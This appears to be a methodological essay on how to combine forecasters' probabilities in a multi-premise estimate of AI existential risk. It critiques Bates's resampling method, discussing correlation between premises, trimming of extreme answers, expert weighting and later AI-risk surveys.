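Over long horizons, the spread of forecasts is more likely to understate uncertainty than to overstate it, at least when the questions are clear enough that all forecasters interpret them the same way. An analyst whose only alternative is to include no uncertainty should use the spread.

The argument is enough to show that the risk could plausibly be far below or far above the survey's central figure. But Bates also claims that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That claim requires the width of the distribution to be about right, because the share of the distribution below 3% changes with its width. In a cancer trial, patients' outcomes determine the width of the interval, but there are no comparable data to determine it here.

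### Asking each person for a range

A new survey could avoid much of the problem by asking each person how uncertain they are. In the simplest version, each person gives a median and a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the right figure. If the range is roughly symmetric around the median in log odds, dividing its width on that scale by 2.56 gives a standard deviation.

| | Median | 80% range | Standard deviation in log odds |
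|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 20% to 80% | 1.08 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 2% to 40% | 1.36 |

The variance within each person's forecast averages about 1.51, and the variance between their medians is about 1.21. The total is 2.72, a standard deviation of 1.65. Resampling the two medians would capture only the variance between them, which is 44% of the total.

A median and a range still can't describe a belief with two peaks. To capture one, the survey can copy the European Central Bank's design and have people divide 100 points among fixed bands, such as under 1%, 1% to 3%, 3% to 10% and so on, up to over 99%. The respondent expecting a coin toss would put all 100 points in the middle band, and the torn respondent would put 50 near each end.

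The question also has to specify what the range is about. An inflation forecaster's range covers a figure that a statistics office will publish, but a premise about AI will turn out either true or false. The survey could follow de Finetti by naming something respondents might learn, such as how well the best alignment methods work on much more capable systems, and asking how their answers might change. Those possible answers should average to the person's single answer today, so collecting both would test Bates's suggestion that the single answers are too high. If respondents who answer 60% give distributions that average 45%, that would support his suggestion.

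Some people won't be able to give precise weights. Following the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill, Zanetti asks why someone who struggles to give a precise probability should find it easier to give a precise weight to each possible probability. He suggests using a set of nested ranges instead, each with a level of confidence stated in words. A forecaster might have high confidence that a premise's probability is between 5% and 80%, and medium confidence that it is between 20% and 50%. This method no longer gives the low-risk share as a single figure, but it may be closer to what people believe.

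With distributions in hand, the analyst can model the two kinds of spread separately:

1. Draw a forecaster for the premise, then draw a probability from that forecaster's own distribution. This keeps the assumption that one forecaster is right, but includes each person's doubts.
2. Run a second version that pools the forecasters' central answers and shrinks the variance between them according to an effective number of independent people. Keep the individual doubts in this version too, since people who are all unsure for the same reason don't become surer by being averaged.
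3. Add a shared error to every forecaster's answer in log odds, and repeat the run with standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2.

We can't tell from the survey which value of the shared error is right, so the low-risk share should be published for every value. In the earlier example with 42 people and a spread of 1.5, raising the shared error from 0 to 2 raised the low-risk share from almost zero to about 40%.

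## Checking whether each forecaster's answers are correlated

Even with better data on how uncertain each person is, resampling would still have a problem because it picks a forecaster separately for each premise. This assumes that a person's view of one premise is unrelated to their view of the others. With 42 respondents and six questions, the chance that a single person supplies all six answers in a synthetic estimate is 1 in 42⁵, or about one in 130 million. But people's answers are often correlated. For example, someone who thinks alignment is hard may, for the same reasons, doubt that humanity could stop a misaligned system.

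Conditional questions don't solve this. They make each forecaster account for the connections they see between steps, but the people who give high answers to one question may still give high answers to the rest.

### The covariance identity

Suppose *n* forecasters answer two premises, with mean answers m₁ and m₂. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ p[i, 1] × p[i, 2] = m₁ × m₂ + cov,

where cov = (1/n) Σᵢ (p[i, 1] − m₁) × (p[i, 2] − m₂).

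The left-hand side is the mean of the individual products, and m₁ × m₂ is the mean that independent resampling gives. The difference is the covariance, which is positive when people who are above average on one premise tend to be above average on the other.

Forecasters A, B and C from the earlier example have mean answers of 60% and 45% to the first two premises, which multiply to 27%. Their individual products for those premises are 72%, 30% and 1.5%, which average 34.5%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is the covariance. For a longer chain, the analyst can repeat the step, treating each person's product so far as a single answer. Over all three premises, the individual products average 26.7%, compared with 14.4% for the synthetic estimates.

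The covariance can also be negative. The two forecasters who answered 10% and 90% in opposite orders both put the risk at 9%, but resampling gives a mean of 25%.

### Aida and Bjorn

One of Bates's commenters illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida answers 10% to all six premises and Bjorn answers 99%, so the product of her answers is one in a million and the product of his is about 94%.

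Mixing their answers gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations. The one with only Bjorn's answers comes to 94%, and the six with exactly one of Aida's each come to about 9.5%. The other 57 are all below 1%.

| | Individual products | Synthetic estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Low-risk share at 3% | 50% | 89% |

Averaging the individual products assumes that either Aida or Bjorn is right about all six premises. Mixing assumes that the two are equally likely to be right about each premise, independently of the other premises, so each is usually right about two to four of the six. The commenter found this implausible for two people who differ so consistently. If Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first premise, we should trust him less on the others.

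The chain itself requires a similar adjustment, because the question about premise 2 assumes that premise 1 came true. Bjorn gave that a 99% chance and Aida gave it 10%. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey of ways to combine people's probabilities, present a theorem by Howard Raiffa that gives the new weights. If a forecaster starts with weight λ and gave the evidence probability P(E), while the other gave it Q(E), the new weight is

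λ′ = λP(E) / [λP(E) + (1 − λ)Q(E)].

With equal starting weights, Bjorn's weight rises to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.10), or 90.8%, before anyone averages the answers to premise 2. Repeating this along the chain gives:

| Premise | Bjorn's weight | Weighted average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 5 and 6 | over 99.9% | 99.0% each |

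Multiplying the averages gives 47%, which is the mean of the two individual products. Resampling instead keeps Bjorn's weight at 50% throughout, so it gives 2.6%.

This argument is strong if one forecaster is right about the whole problem. It is weaker if Aida is an expert on commercial incentives and Bjorn on computer security, because her success on one premise is then little evidence about his answer to another. Most real groups probably fall between these cases.

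### What research on pooling shows

The same covariance appears in a much older debate about whether a group should preserve its members' judgments that two events are independent. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Bill and Sue both think that a coin toss is independent of the weather.

| | Heads | Rain | Heads and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Sue | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Average | 42.5% | 55% | 20.75% |

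If the group thought the events were independent, it would give heads and rain a probability of 42.5% × 55% = 23.375%. The average of Bill's and Sue's own answers is lower, at 20.75%, so the averaged opinion treats rain as evidence against heads. This sounds absurd, but rain would be a point in favour of Bill, who expected it, and Bill thinks heads is unlikely. With weights λ and 1 − λ, the gap is

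λ(1 − λ) × (difference in their answers on heads) × (difference in their answers on rain).

It disappears only if one person has all the weight or they agree about at least one of the events.

Elkin and Pettigrew think the group has a practical reason to avoid this gap. A bookmaker can offer Bill and Sue four bets that look fair to them but guarantee a loss of $52.50. This works only because they use 20.75% to price some bets and the independence rule to price others. Either set of prices on its own adds up to 100% and avoids the guaranteed loss. The example is therefore a good reason to use one method consistently, but it doesn't show which one is right for AI risk.

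No simple average avoids the choice. In a 1983 reply to a critic of averaging, Lehrer and Wagner considered methods in which the group's probability for a proposition depends only on the members' probabilities for that proposition. They showed that if such a method always preserves judgments of independence, and also meets another condition that they and the critic both wanted, one member alone determines the result. They also argued that for many problems no theory settles in advance which events are independent, which is certainly true of Carlsmith's premises.

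There is also a case for combining answers premise by premise. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List (2017) describe a group that first agrees on probabilities for basic propositions and then derives its conclusions from them. They note that agreement about a conclusion can be "spurious" if people disagree about the reasons for it. The forecasters who both reached 9% by opposite routes are an example, since each thinks the other is badly wrong about both premises. Even with this approach, the group needs to estimate how the premises are correlated. For example, it can't calculate the probability of both rain and heat from their separate probabilities alone. Dietrich and List suggest that the estimate could come from the members' own probabilities.

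Bates's questions are conditional, so multiplying the group's answers is coherent, but it discards information about who gave which answers. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of someone who phones two political scientists to ask whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. A political scientist's answer about extraterrestrials may be a good reason to ignore their answer about where Nixon lives, but pooling each question separately can't take that into account.

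### Individual products in Bates's survey

Bates called correlation "unquestionably the strongest argument against" his method as applied to AI risk. When a commenter suggested comparing the synthetic estimates with the respondents' own products, he ran the check:

| | Individual products | Synthetic estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 17.3% | about 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 2.3% | about 1.6% |

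He concluded that correlation might be lowering his result by about 50%, "give or take", which he considered tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. The drop is about 44% for the arithmetic mean and 30% for the geometric mean of odds.

That defence works if the only question is whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%. It doesn't work for the contest he was entering, because a mean of 9.6% is well below the Future Fund's 15%, while 17.3% is above it. An analyst who kept each person's answers together would have found no reason to lower the fund's estimate.

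Some of the gap could be chance, since there are only 42 individual products. A permutation test would check this by shuffling the answers to each question among the respondents, recalculating the mean of the 42 products, and repeating this a few thousand times to see how often the mean reaches 17.3%. Bates didn't report such a test, but a rough calculation suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the synthetic estimates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which would fit the shares he published, the mean of 42 unrelated products would typically vary by about 2.3 points, while the actual gap is 7.7 points.

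Missing answers are another possible cause. With complete data, one summary should be the same in both columns, namely the ordinary geometric mean of the probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and mixing doesn't change the average of each factor's logarithm. For Aida and Bjorn, this geometric mean is about 0.1% either way. If the two figures differ by more than simulation noise in a real survey, missing answers must be responsible. (The geometric mean of *odds* can still change, because odds grow much faster than probabilities near 100%.)

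The same fact helps predict how correlation affects the low-risk share. Positive correlation between the logarithms spreads the products further apart without moving their centre. The share falls if the centre is far below 3%, as for Aida and Bjorn, because some products move above the threshold, but it can rise if the centre is well above 3%. In Bates's survey the centre is only a little below 3%, so the share seems more likely to fall than to rise, though the fall may be small. Counting how many of the 42 individual products were below 3% would settle this, but Bates reported only their averages.

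### The correlation table

Bates also published a table of correlations between the answers to different questions, highlighting those with a *p*-value below 0.05. He saw more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment, and more positive correlations than negative ones. He took the positive ones as some evidence of a general factor of optimism. But he thought the results would still hold with correlations of this size, partly because the skew remained when he merged some of the steps.

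With 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at that level, but much smaller correlations matter when six answers are multiplied together. If the logarithms of the answers have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the logarithm of the product is 1 + 5ρ times what it would be without correlation. A correlation of 0.2 between every pair would double the variance, even though most of the pairs in the table would probably look insignificant.

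Another commenter objected that Bates should have calculated the correlations on logarithms, because the answers are multiplied. Three invented forecasters show how much this can matter:

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Individual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| E | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| F | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.29 for the probabilities and +0.82 for their logarithms. On the ordinary scale, F's answers are only about ten percentage points below the 10% answers, so the correlation mostly reflects the contrast between D and E. On a logarithmic scale, F's answers to both premises are far below D's and E's, which makes the correlation positive.

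Mixing the answers raises the mean from 5.3% to 9.0%, as the negative correlation implies. But it doubles the low-risk share, from one in three to six in nine, because F's tiny answers are now paired with D's and E's high ones. The objection therefore holds for the low-risk share, which was Bates's main result. For the mean, the relevant quantity is the covariance of the ordinary probabilities, at least with two premises, so an analyst should calculate both.

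### Counting the people who gave low answers

A simpler test uses the 19 answers below 10% in Bates's survey. They came from ten people, or 24% of the respondents, but about 37% of the synthetic estimates would include at least one such answer.

This calculation assumes that all 42 people answered all six questions and that low answers were equally common on each. On those assumptions, it is also possible to work out how many people should have given each number of low answers if the answers were unrelated:

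| Answers below 10% | People in the survey | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 26.2 |
| One | 5 | 12.8 |
| Two | 2 | 2.6 |
| Three or more | 3 | 0.3 |

Low answers clearly cluster among a few people. If the 19 low answers had fallen at random, about 16 people would have given at least one, and as few as ten would be very unusual. If low answers were more common on some questions than others, the clustering would be even more striking, because each person answers each question only once.

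Mixing takes low answers from a small group of people who each gave several and spreads them over many more synthetic estimates. The clustering of low answers doesn't show exactly how much mixing inflates the low-risk share, because a person's overall estimate can be below 3% even if none of their answers is below 10%. For example, six answers of 55% multiply to 2.8%.

### A shared cause or an answering habit

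Whether to keep the correlation depends on where it comes from. Some of it may reflect a shared cause in the world, such as Bates's example of whole-brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain. If that is the best route to AGI, it could change when AGI arrives and also make alignment easier, because the system would start with human values. Similarly, if AI proves more powerful than people expect, companies may be more eager to deploy it and humanity may be less able to stop it. Forecasters who disagree about such a cause will differ on several premises at once, and whoever is right about the cause will tend to be right about all of them. Mixing answers from both sides creates scenarios that neither side thinks are likely.

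Correlation can also come from how people answer surveys. An optimistic person may choose a low number for every question without thinking much about any of them. Someone else may stay close to 50% throughout because anything else feels overconfident. A person who forgets to assume the earlier steps have happened may give answers that are too low for every later step. An analyst would want to correct these habits, but mixing is a crude way to do so because it removes the correlation while leaving every mistaken answer in the pool.

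There is some evidence that people have a general level of concern about AI. Clearer Thinking asked survey respondents about 16 possible concerns and found that every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. One factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, but this is not really separate evidence, since an average correlation of 0.48 across 16 questions implies a share of about (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%. The survey measured concerns rather than conditional probabilities, so the 0.48 can't simply be applied to Carlsmith's premises. A general level of concern might be a habit, or it might follow from a considered view about how powerful AI will become.

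Some of the correlation among experts is unavoidable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed AI experts to find out what drives their disagreement, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. To reach 99% by multiplying six answers, a forecaster must give at least 99% for each. A group that includes such a forecaster and several sceptics will almost certainly have correlated answers.

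A survey could help separate these explanations by asking people why they gave their answers, or by asking for the same probabilities under different assumptions about a suspected cause. If the correlation mostly disappears when everyone assumes, say, that AI progress is slow, differing views about the speed of progress probably explain it. If the same people still give the lowest answers to everything, a habit or some other shared belief is a more likely cause.

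### Ways to keep the correlation

The simplest remedy is to resample whole respondents, drawing one person for each run and using all six of their answers. This keeps every correlation in the data without assuming what form it takes. With equal weights, the resulting distribution is just the 42 individual products, so the analyst needs a simulation only to bootstrap the uncertainty from having so few people. But this method also preserves answering habits, and it never combines one person's knowledge of a premise with another person's knowledge of the next.

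A spreadsheet can easily model partial correlation. On each run, it uses all of one respondent's answers with probability *c* and otherwise mixes answers from different respondents. For Aida and Bjorn, *c* = 0.5 gives a mean of about 25% and a low-risk share of about 70%. For Bates's survey, it gives a mean of about 13.5%. Choosing *c* requires a judgment about how often a forecaster who is right about one premise is right about the rest, so the analyst should report results for several values.

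The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn suggested a copula, a function that specifies how several quantities move together without changing the distribution of each one. The most common kind, a Gaussian copula, works as follows:

1. Estimate the correlation between each pair of questions, using ranks or logarithms.
2. Draw six numbers from bell curves with those correlations.
3. Convert each number to a percentile. For example, a draw of 1.0 is at the 84th percentile and a draw of 0.3 is at the 62nd.
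4. Read off the answer at that percentile in the sorted list for the question. With 42 answers, these would be the 36th lowest and the 26th lowest.
5. Multiply the six answers, and repeat.

A copula with all correlations set to zero reproduces ordinary resampling. Setting them all to 1 matches the lowest answer to each question with the lowest answers to all the others. A copula can also use any correlations between these extremes, so it can combine answers from different people while preserving how answers to different questions are related. But six questions require 15 correlations, and with 42 respondents each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.15. A Gaussian copula also tends to understate how often extreme values occur together, which is a serious weakness in a survey where three people gave ten of the 19 answers below 10%.

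Modelling a common factor needs fewer numbers. In log odds,

answer = average for the question + the person's general level of concern + a remainder,

where the general level is the same for all six of a person's answers. It differs from the shared error in the previous section, which moves everyone's answers to a question together. Here the correlation between any two questions is the variance of the general level divided by the total variance, so the analyst has one correlation to estimate instead of 15. The cost is the assumption that the same factor affects every question equally, which Bates's table gives some reason to doubt, because most of the correlation he saw involved alignment.

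The earlier example, with bell curves around the six survey averages and a spread of 1.5, gives a sense of the possible range:

| | No correlation | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 13% | about 29% |
| Low-risk share at 3% | just over 20% | about 26% |

The mean more than doubles, while the low-risk share rises slightly because the centre of this distribution is above 3%.

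A common factor also lets the analyst treat the two sources of correlation differently. The analyst can leave the general level unchanged if it reflects real disagreement about the world, or shrink it towards the group's average before multiplying if it is only a habit. Shrinking it removes the habit's contribution to both the spread and the correlation. The analyst can't tell from the answers alone how much to shrink it, and so needs to either use the respondents' reasons or report a range of results.

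## Weighting forecasters who are not equally reliable

Resampling normally draws every respondent equally often, whether they have studied AI for years or rushed through the form. One careless answer among 42 has little effect on an arithmetic mean but can change a geometric mean much more. If somebody who means 57% types 1% by mistake, the arithmetic mean of the answers to that question falls by 1.3 percentage points, which lowers the mean of the synthetic estimates by about 2%. But one synthetic estimate in 42 is now multiplied by 1% instead of 57%, which lowers the ordinary geometric mean of the estimates by about 9%. Typing 99% by mistake would have raised it by only about 1%.

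In the example with forecasters A, B and C, deleting C's answer of 5% to premise 2 leaves 18 possible estimates, none below 3%, even though C's other two answers are still in use. An analyst who doubts C's reliability but doesn't want to delete any answers can draw C less often, by picking each forecaster with a chosen probability instead of 1/n. In the table, A and B share the remaining weight equally.

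| C's weight | Low-risk share at 3% | Mean of the synthetic estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 27% |
| 20% | 17% | 21% |
| 33% (equal weights) | 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 58% | 6% |

### Dropping the extreme answers

One of Bates's commenters asked how much his result depended on outliers. Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, had discarded the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts for each step when estimating nuclear risk. The commenter thought Bates had more reason to do the same, because his respondents might include people who had not thought much about AI risk, were bad at giving probabilities or had put little effort into the survey.

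When Bates then dropped the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The distribution still leaned towards low risk, but worlds with extremely low risk became much rarer. He called this an important limitation that he had "totally overlooked". In the Future Fund's contest, 1.6% was well past the threshold for the largest prize, while 7% would only just have reached the threshold for the smaller one.

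The change is so large because trimming removes roughly the four lowest answers to each question, or 24 in total, and the whole survey contained only 19 answers below 10%. After trimming, Bates found that answers still spanned an order of magnitude on only one question, whether AI's power grows until humanity loses control.

Removing the same number of answers from both ends has a lopsided effect on a product, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose a chain has six questions, and ten people's answers to each are 1%, 20%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%.

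| | All ten answers | Without the 1% and the 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer to each question | 57% | 59% |
| Mean of the synthetic estimates | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Geometric mean of the synthetic estimates | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The geometric mean rises more than sevenfold, almost entirely because the 1% is gone.

Bates defended the untrimmed run by arguing that trimming implies we know almost every premise to within a factor of ten. He thought this implausible, given how uncertain a cancer drug's effect can remain after a clinical trial. The commenter replied that we more or less do know them that well. A convincing argument that any of Carlsmith's premises deserved less than 10% would probably have won the main prize, so the fund evidently didn't expect to see one. Bates answered that this was about people's best guesses, whereas he was concerned with the lower end of the plausible range.

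He is right that a best guess of 60% is compatible with a real chance that the correct figure is 5%. But the drug comparison supports a wide range in general, not the particular answers that produced the range in his survey. The low answers came from about ten people, some of whom may have misread a question.

Trimming removes extreme answers whether they come from a misreading or careful thought. David Thorstad, who put the overall risk at one in five million, had read Carlsmith's report and commented on it. Trimming would remove low answers like his but keep a hurried respondent's 40%. A better approach is to judge answers by how people arrived at them. A survey can test whether respondents understand that each question assumes the earlier steps have happened, and ask them to explain any answer below 5% or above 95% in a sentence. The analyst can then exclude people who fail the test, whatever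 numbers they gave.

### Using only the experts

Bates also ran the analysis on the 14 respondents who described themselves as full or marginal experts. Between 35% and 40% of their synthetic estimates were below 3%, compared with about half for the full survey.

Nearly all of the difference came from the question of whether humanity would correct a misbehaving AI. Non-experts thought the odds were roughly even, while experts thought there was a 75% chance that humanity would fail. The survey can't show whether experts know something about this that others don't or whether, as Bates suggested, only people who already find AI worrying will spend the time needed to become experts.

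He preferred the full survey partly because "expert" has no objective definition, which is a fair point when people classify themselves. He also preferred it because its central estimate was closer to the Future Fund's, but that is a poor reason, since the essay was meant to test the fund's estimate.

The experts-only result is also less stable because it draws on 14 people. Each one supplies at least one of the six answers in about 36% of the synthetic estimates, so a single unusual expert could account for much of the gap between the two runs.

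### Who answers, and when

In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. The lowest of the 44 respondents' estimates was 1.9%, which is higher than Bates's headline figure of 1.6%. The averages were between 20% and 40%, depending on the question and the type of average. A commenter who pointed this out to Bates guessed that the choice of respondents matters more than how an analyst treats their estimates.

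Bates agreed that it makes a big difference. He also said that almost everyone in his own survey had put the overall risk above 1.6%. He compared them to the astronomers who expected many alien civilisations before Sandberg and colleagues carried the uncertainty through the calculation. But spreading out the premise estimates doesn't lower their mean, so the comparison doesn't explain why nearly all of these people would be too pessimistic.

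Later surveys support the commenter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups that answered nearly the same question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject, the median was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. Slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but self-selection probably explains a large part of it.

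The most regular source of new figures is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which started with more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range forecasts). It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI causing one at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

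The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these figures with forecasts from four leading AI models. The models' median was 6% by 2050 (individual answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%) and 12.3% by 2100. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. Their answers are weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because the models learn from much of the same text and so probably share many of the same errors.

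| Who answered | When | Outcome | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | Roughly the same as for LEAP | 12.3% |
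| 241 AI models | 2026 | Same as for the 2023 researchers | 10% |

These numbers aren't interchangeable, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential, and humanity could lose control permanently without mass deaths. None of the surveys in the table asked about Carlsmith's individual premises, so their results can be used to check a total but can't be resampled in his chain. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result gives some indication of the mood in the field, but it isn't a probability.

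A question's wording can change low estimates by orders of magnitude. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the general public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one phrasing and one in 15 million under another. Resampling answers to the second version would produce very many low-risk worlds.

That tournament also gives some idea of how well answers from 2022 have aged. It was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters between June and October, ending shortly after the Future Fund announced its contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress:

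| Outcome that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Bates's respondents may have made a similar mistake, since ten of the 42 expected AGI in 2070 or later. The median summit attendee surveyed in February 2026 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

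Faster progress most obviously affects Carlsmith's first premise, which Bates had removed, but it can also affect the later premises by leaving less time to prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who pictured slow progress when answering Bates in 2022 might therefore give noticeably higher answers today. Correcting for this requires running the survey again with the pace stated in the questions. Multiplying the old answers by five wouldn't work, because nobody recorded which pace each respondent had in mind.

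### Scoring forecasters on known answers

Choosing respondents by job title or reputation is a crude way to judge reliability. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method that scores experts on questions to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. It works as follows:

1. For each test question, which asks for a quantity, the expert gives a low figure, a median and a high figure. They should think that there is a 5% chance of the truth being below the low figure and a 5% chance of it being above the high one.
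2. These figures create four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's intervals should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The analyst measures the departure from this pattern with 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the actual share of truths in an interval and p is the expected share.
4. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
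5. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Two invented experts with ten test questions each show how sharply the weights can differ.

| | Truths in each interval | Departure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident expert | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

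Six of the ten true values fell outside the overconfident expert's ranges, which should have contained nine. Narrow ranges would raise this expert's information score, but seldom by enough to offset a calibration score several hundred times lower.

Applying this to AI risk is difficult because the questions that matter don't resolve in time. If a catastrophe happens, it will be too late to adjust the weights, and if it doesn't, forecasters who said 1% and 20% can both claim to have been reasonable. Most of the premises are also conditional. For example, we can score a forecast of whether AI's power would grow until humanity loses control only if AI has first done enormous damage.

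Forecasters could be tested on smaller events instead of the premises, but distinguishing between low probabilities takes many test questions. Suppose one forecaster gives every event a 1% chance and another gives each of them 10%. If none of the events happens, each non-event favours the first forecaster by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It would take 32 independent events to reach odds of 20 to 1.

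AI forecasters could reduce this shortage, because they can answer thousands of short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one model matched superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark in July 2026. But for AI models, as for people, a good score on ordinary events may not carry over to an unprecedented one.

### Does accuracy go with higher or lower risk estimates?

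The Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent relationship, in either direction, between forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations for various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had consistently given lower estimates, that would have been a reason to give low estimates more weight.

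Part of the reason may be that the participants differed little in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. Thirty-eight questions may also be too few to reveal a modest relationship. For now, weights based on these scores would mostly reflect noise.

The choice of test questions could also determine who gets the most weight. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events. A test of such questions favors forecasters who expect little change. But on AI progress, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, and so were more accurate.

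It is unclear how much better the experts are. If each group counts as a single forecaster and the four AI results are independent, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly AI improved, and if they amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Someone who foresaw the benchmark scores doesn't necessarily know whether people could stop a misaligned system, so any extra weight should go mainly to that person's answers on AI progress.

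The funder that rewarded Bates still gave the tournament a separate $75,000 award. When announcing it, Schukraft described the tournament's results as the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI.

### Why the two sides disagree

Giving low answers less weight would be easy to justify if they came mainly from people who had not considered the arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether they did by bringing together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Each side tried to understand the other and to find questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change people's minds.

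The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and both sides could summarise each other's arguments well.

They didn't disagree much about whether powerful AI was coming, either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed more on four later developments:

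- how long AI would take to become far more capable than humans at everything relevant;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

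Timing accounted for a lot of the disagreement. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The groups' median probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. A survey about AI risk can therefore produce far more disagreement with a deadline of 2100 than without one.

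One of the best short-term questions found was whether evaluators would detect dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030. So an analyst may still not know which group to trust after several more years of evidence.

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so having equal numbers on each side doesn't justify weighting the sides equally. The mean risk is about 2% if the concerned group gets 10% of the weight and the sceptics get 90%, about 10% if the weights are equal, and 18% if the concerned group gets 90% and the sceptics get 10%.

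### Fixing the weightings in advance

Since nobody can establish the right weights, an analyst should choose several sets before seeing the answers and publish the results for all of them. A reasonable plan would include:

- equal weights for everyone who passes the comprehension test, as the main result;
- the same data with 5%, 10% and 20% of the answers trimmed from each end;
- experts only, using a criterion that someone else could check, such as published research;
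- concerned and sceptical respondents weighted 25 to 75, 50 to 50 and 75 to 25, choosing a group at the start of each run and drawing all six answers from it, so that the two sides' views don't get mixed;
- weights based on forecasting records, if respondents have answered enough resolved questions about AI.

Each run should report the mean, the median and the low-risk share. Choosing the weights beforehand matters because an analyst who chose them afterwards could get a low-risk share of 8% or 58% from C's answers.

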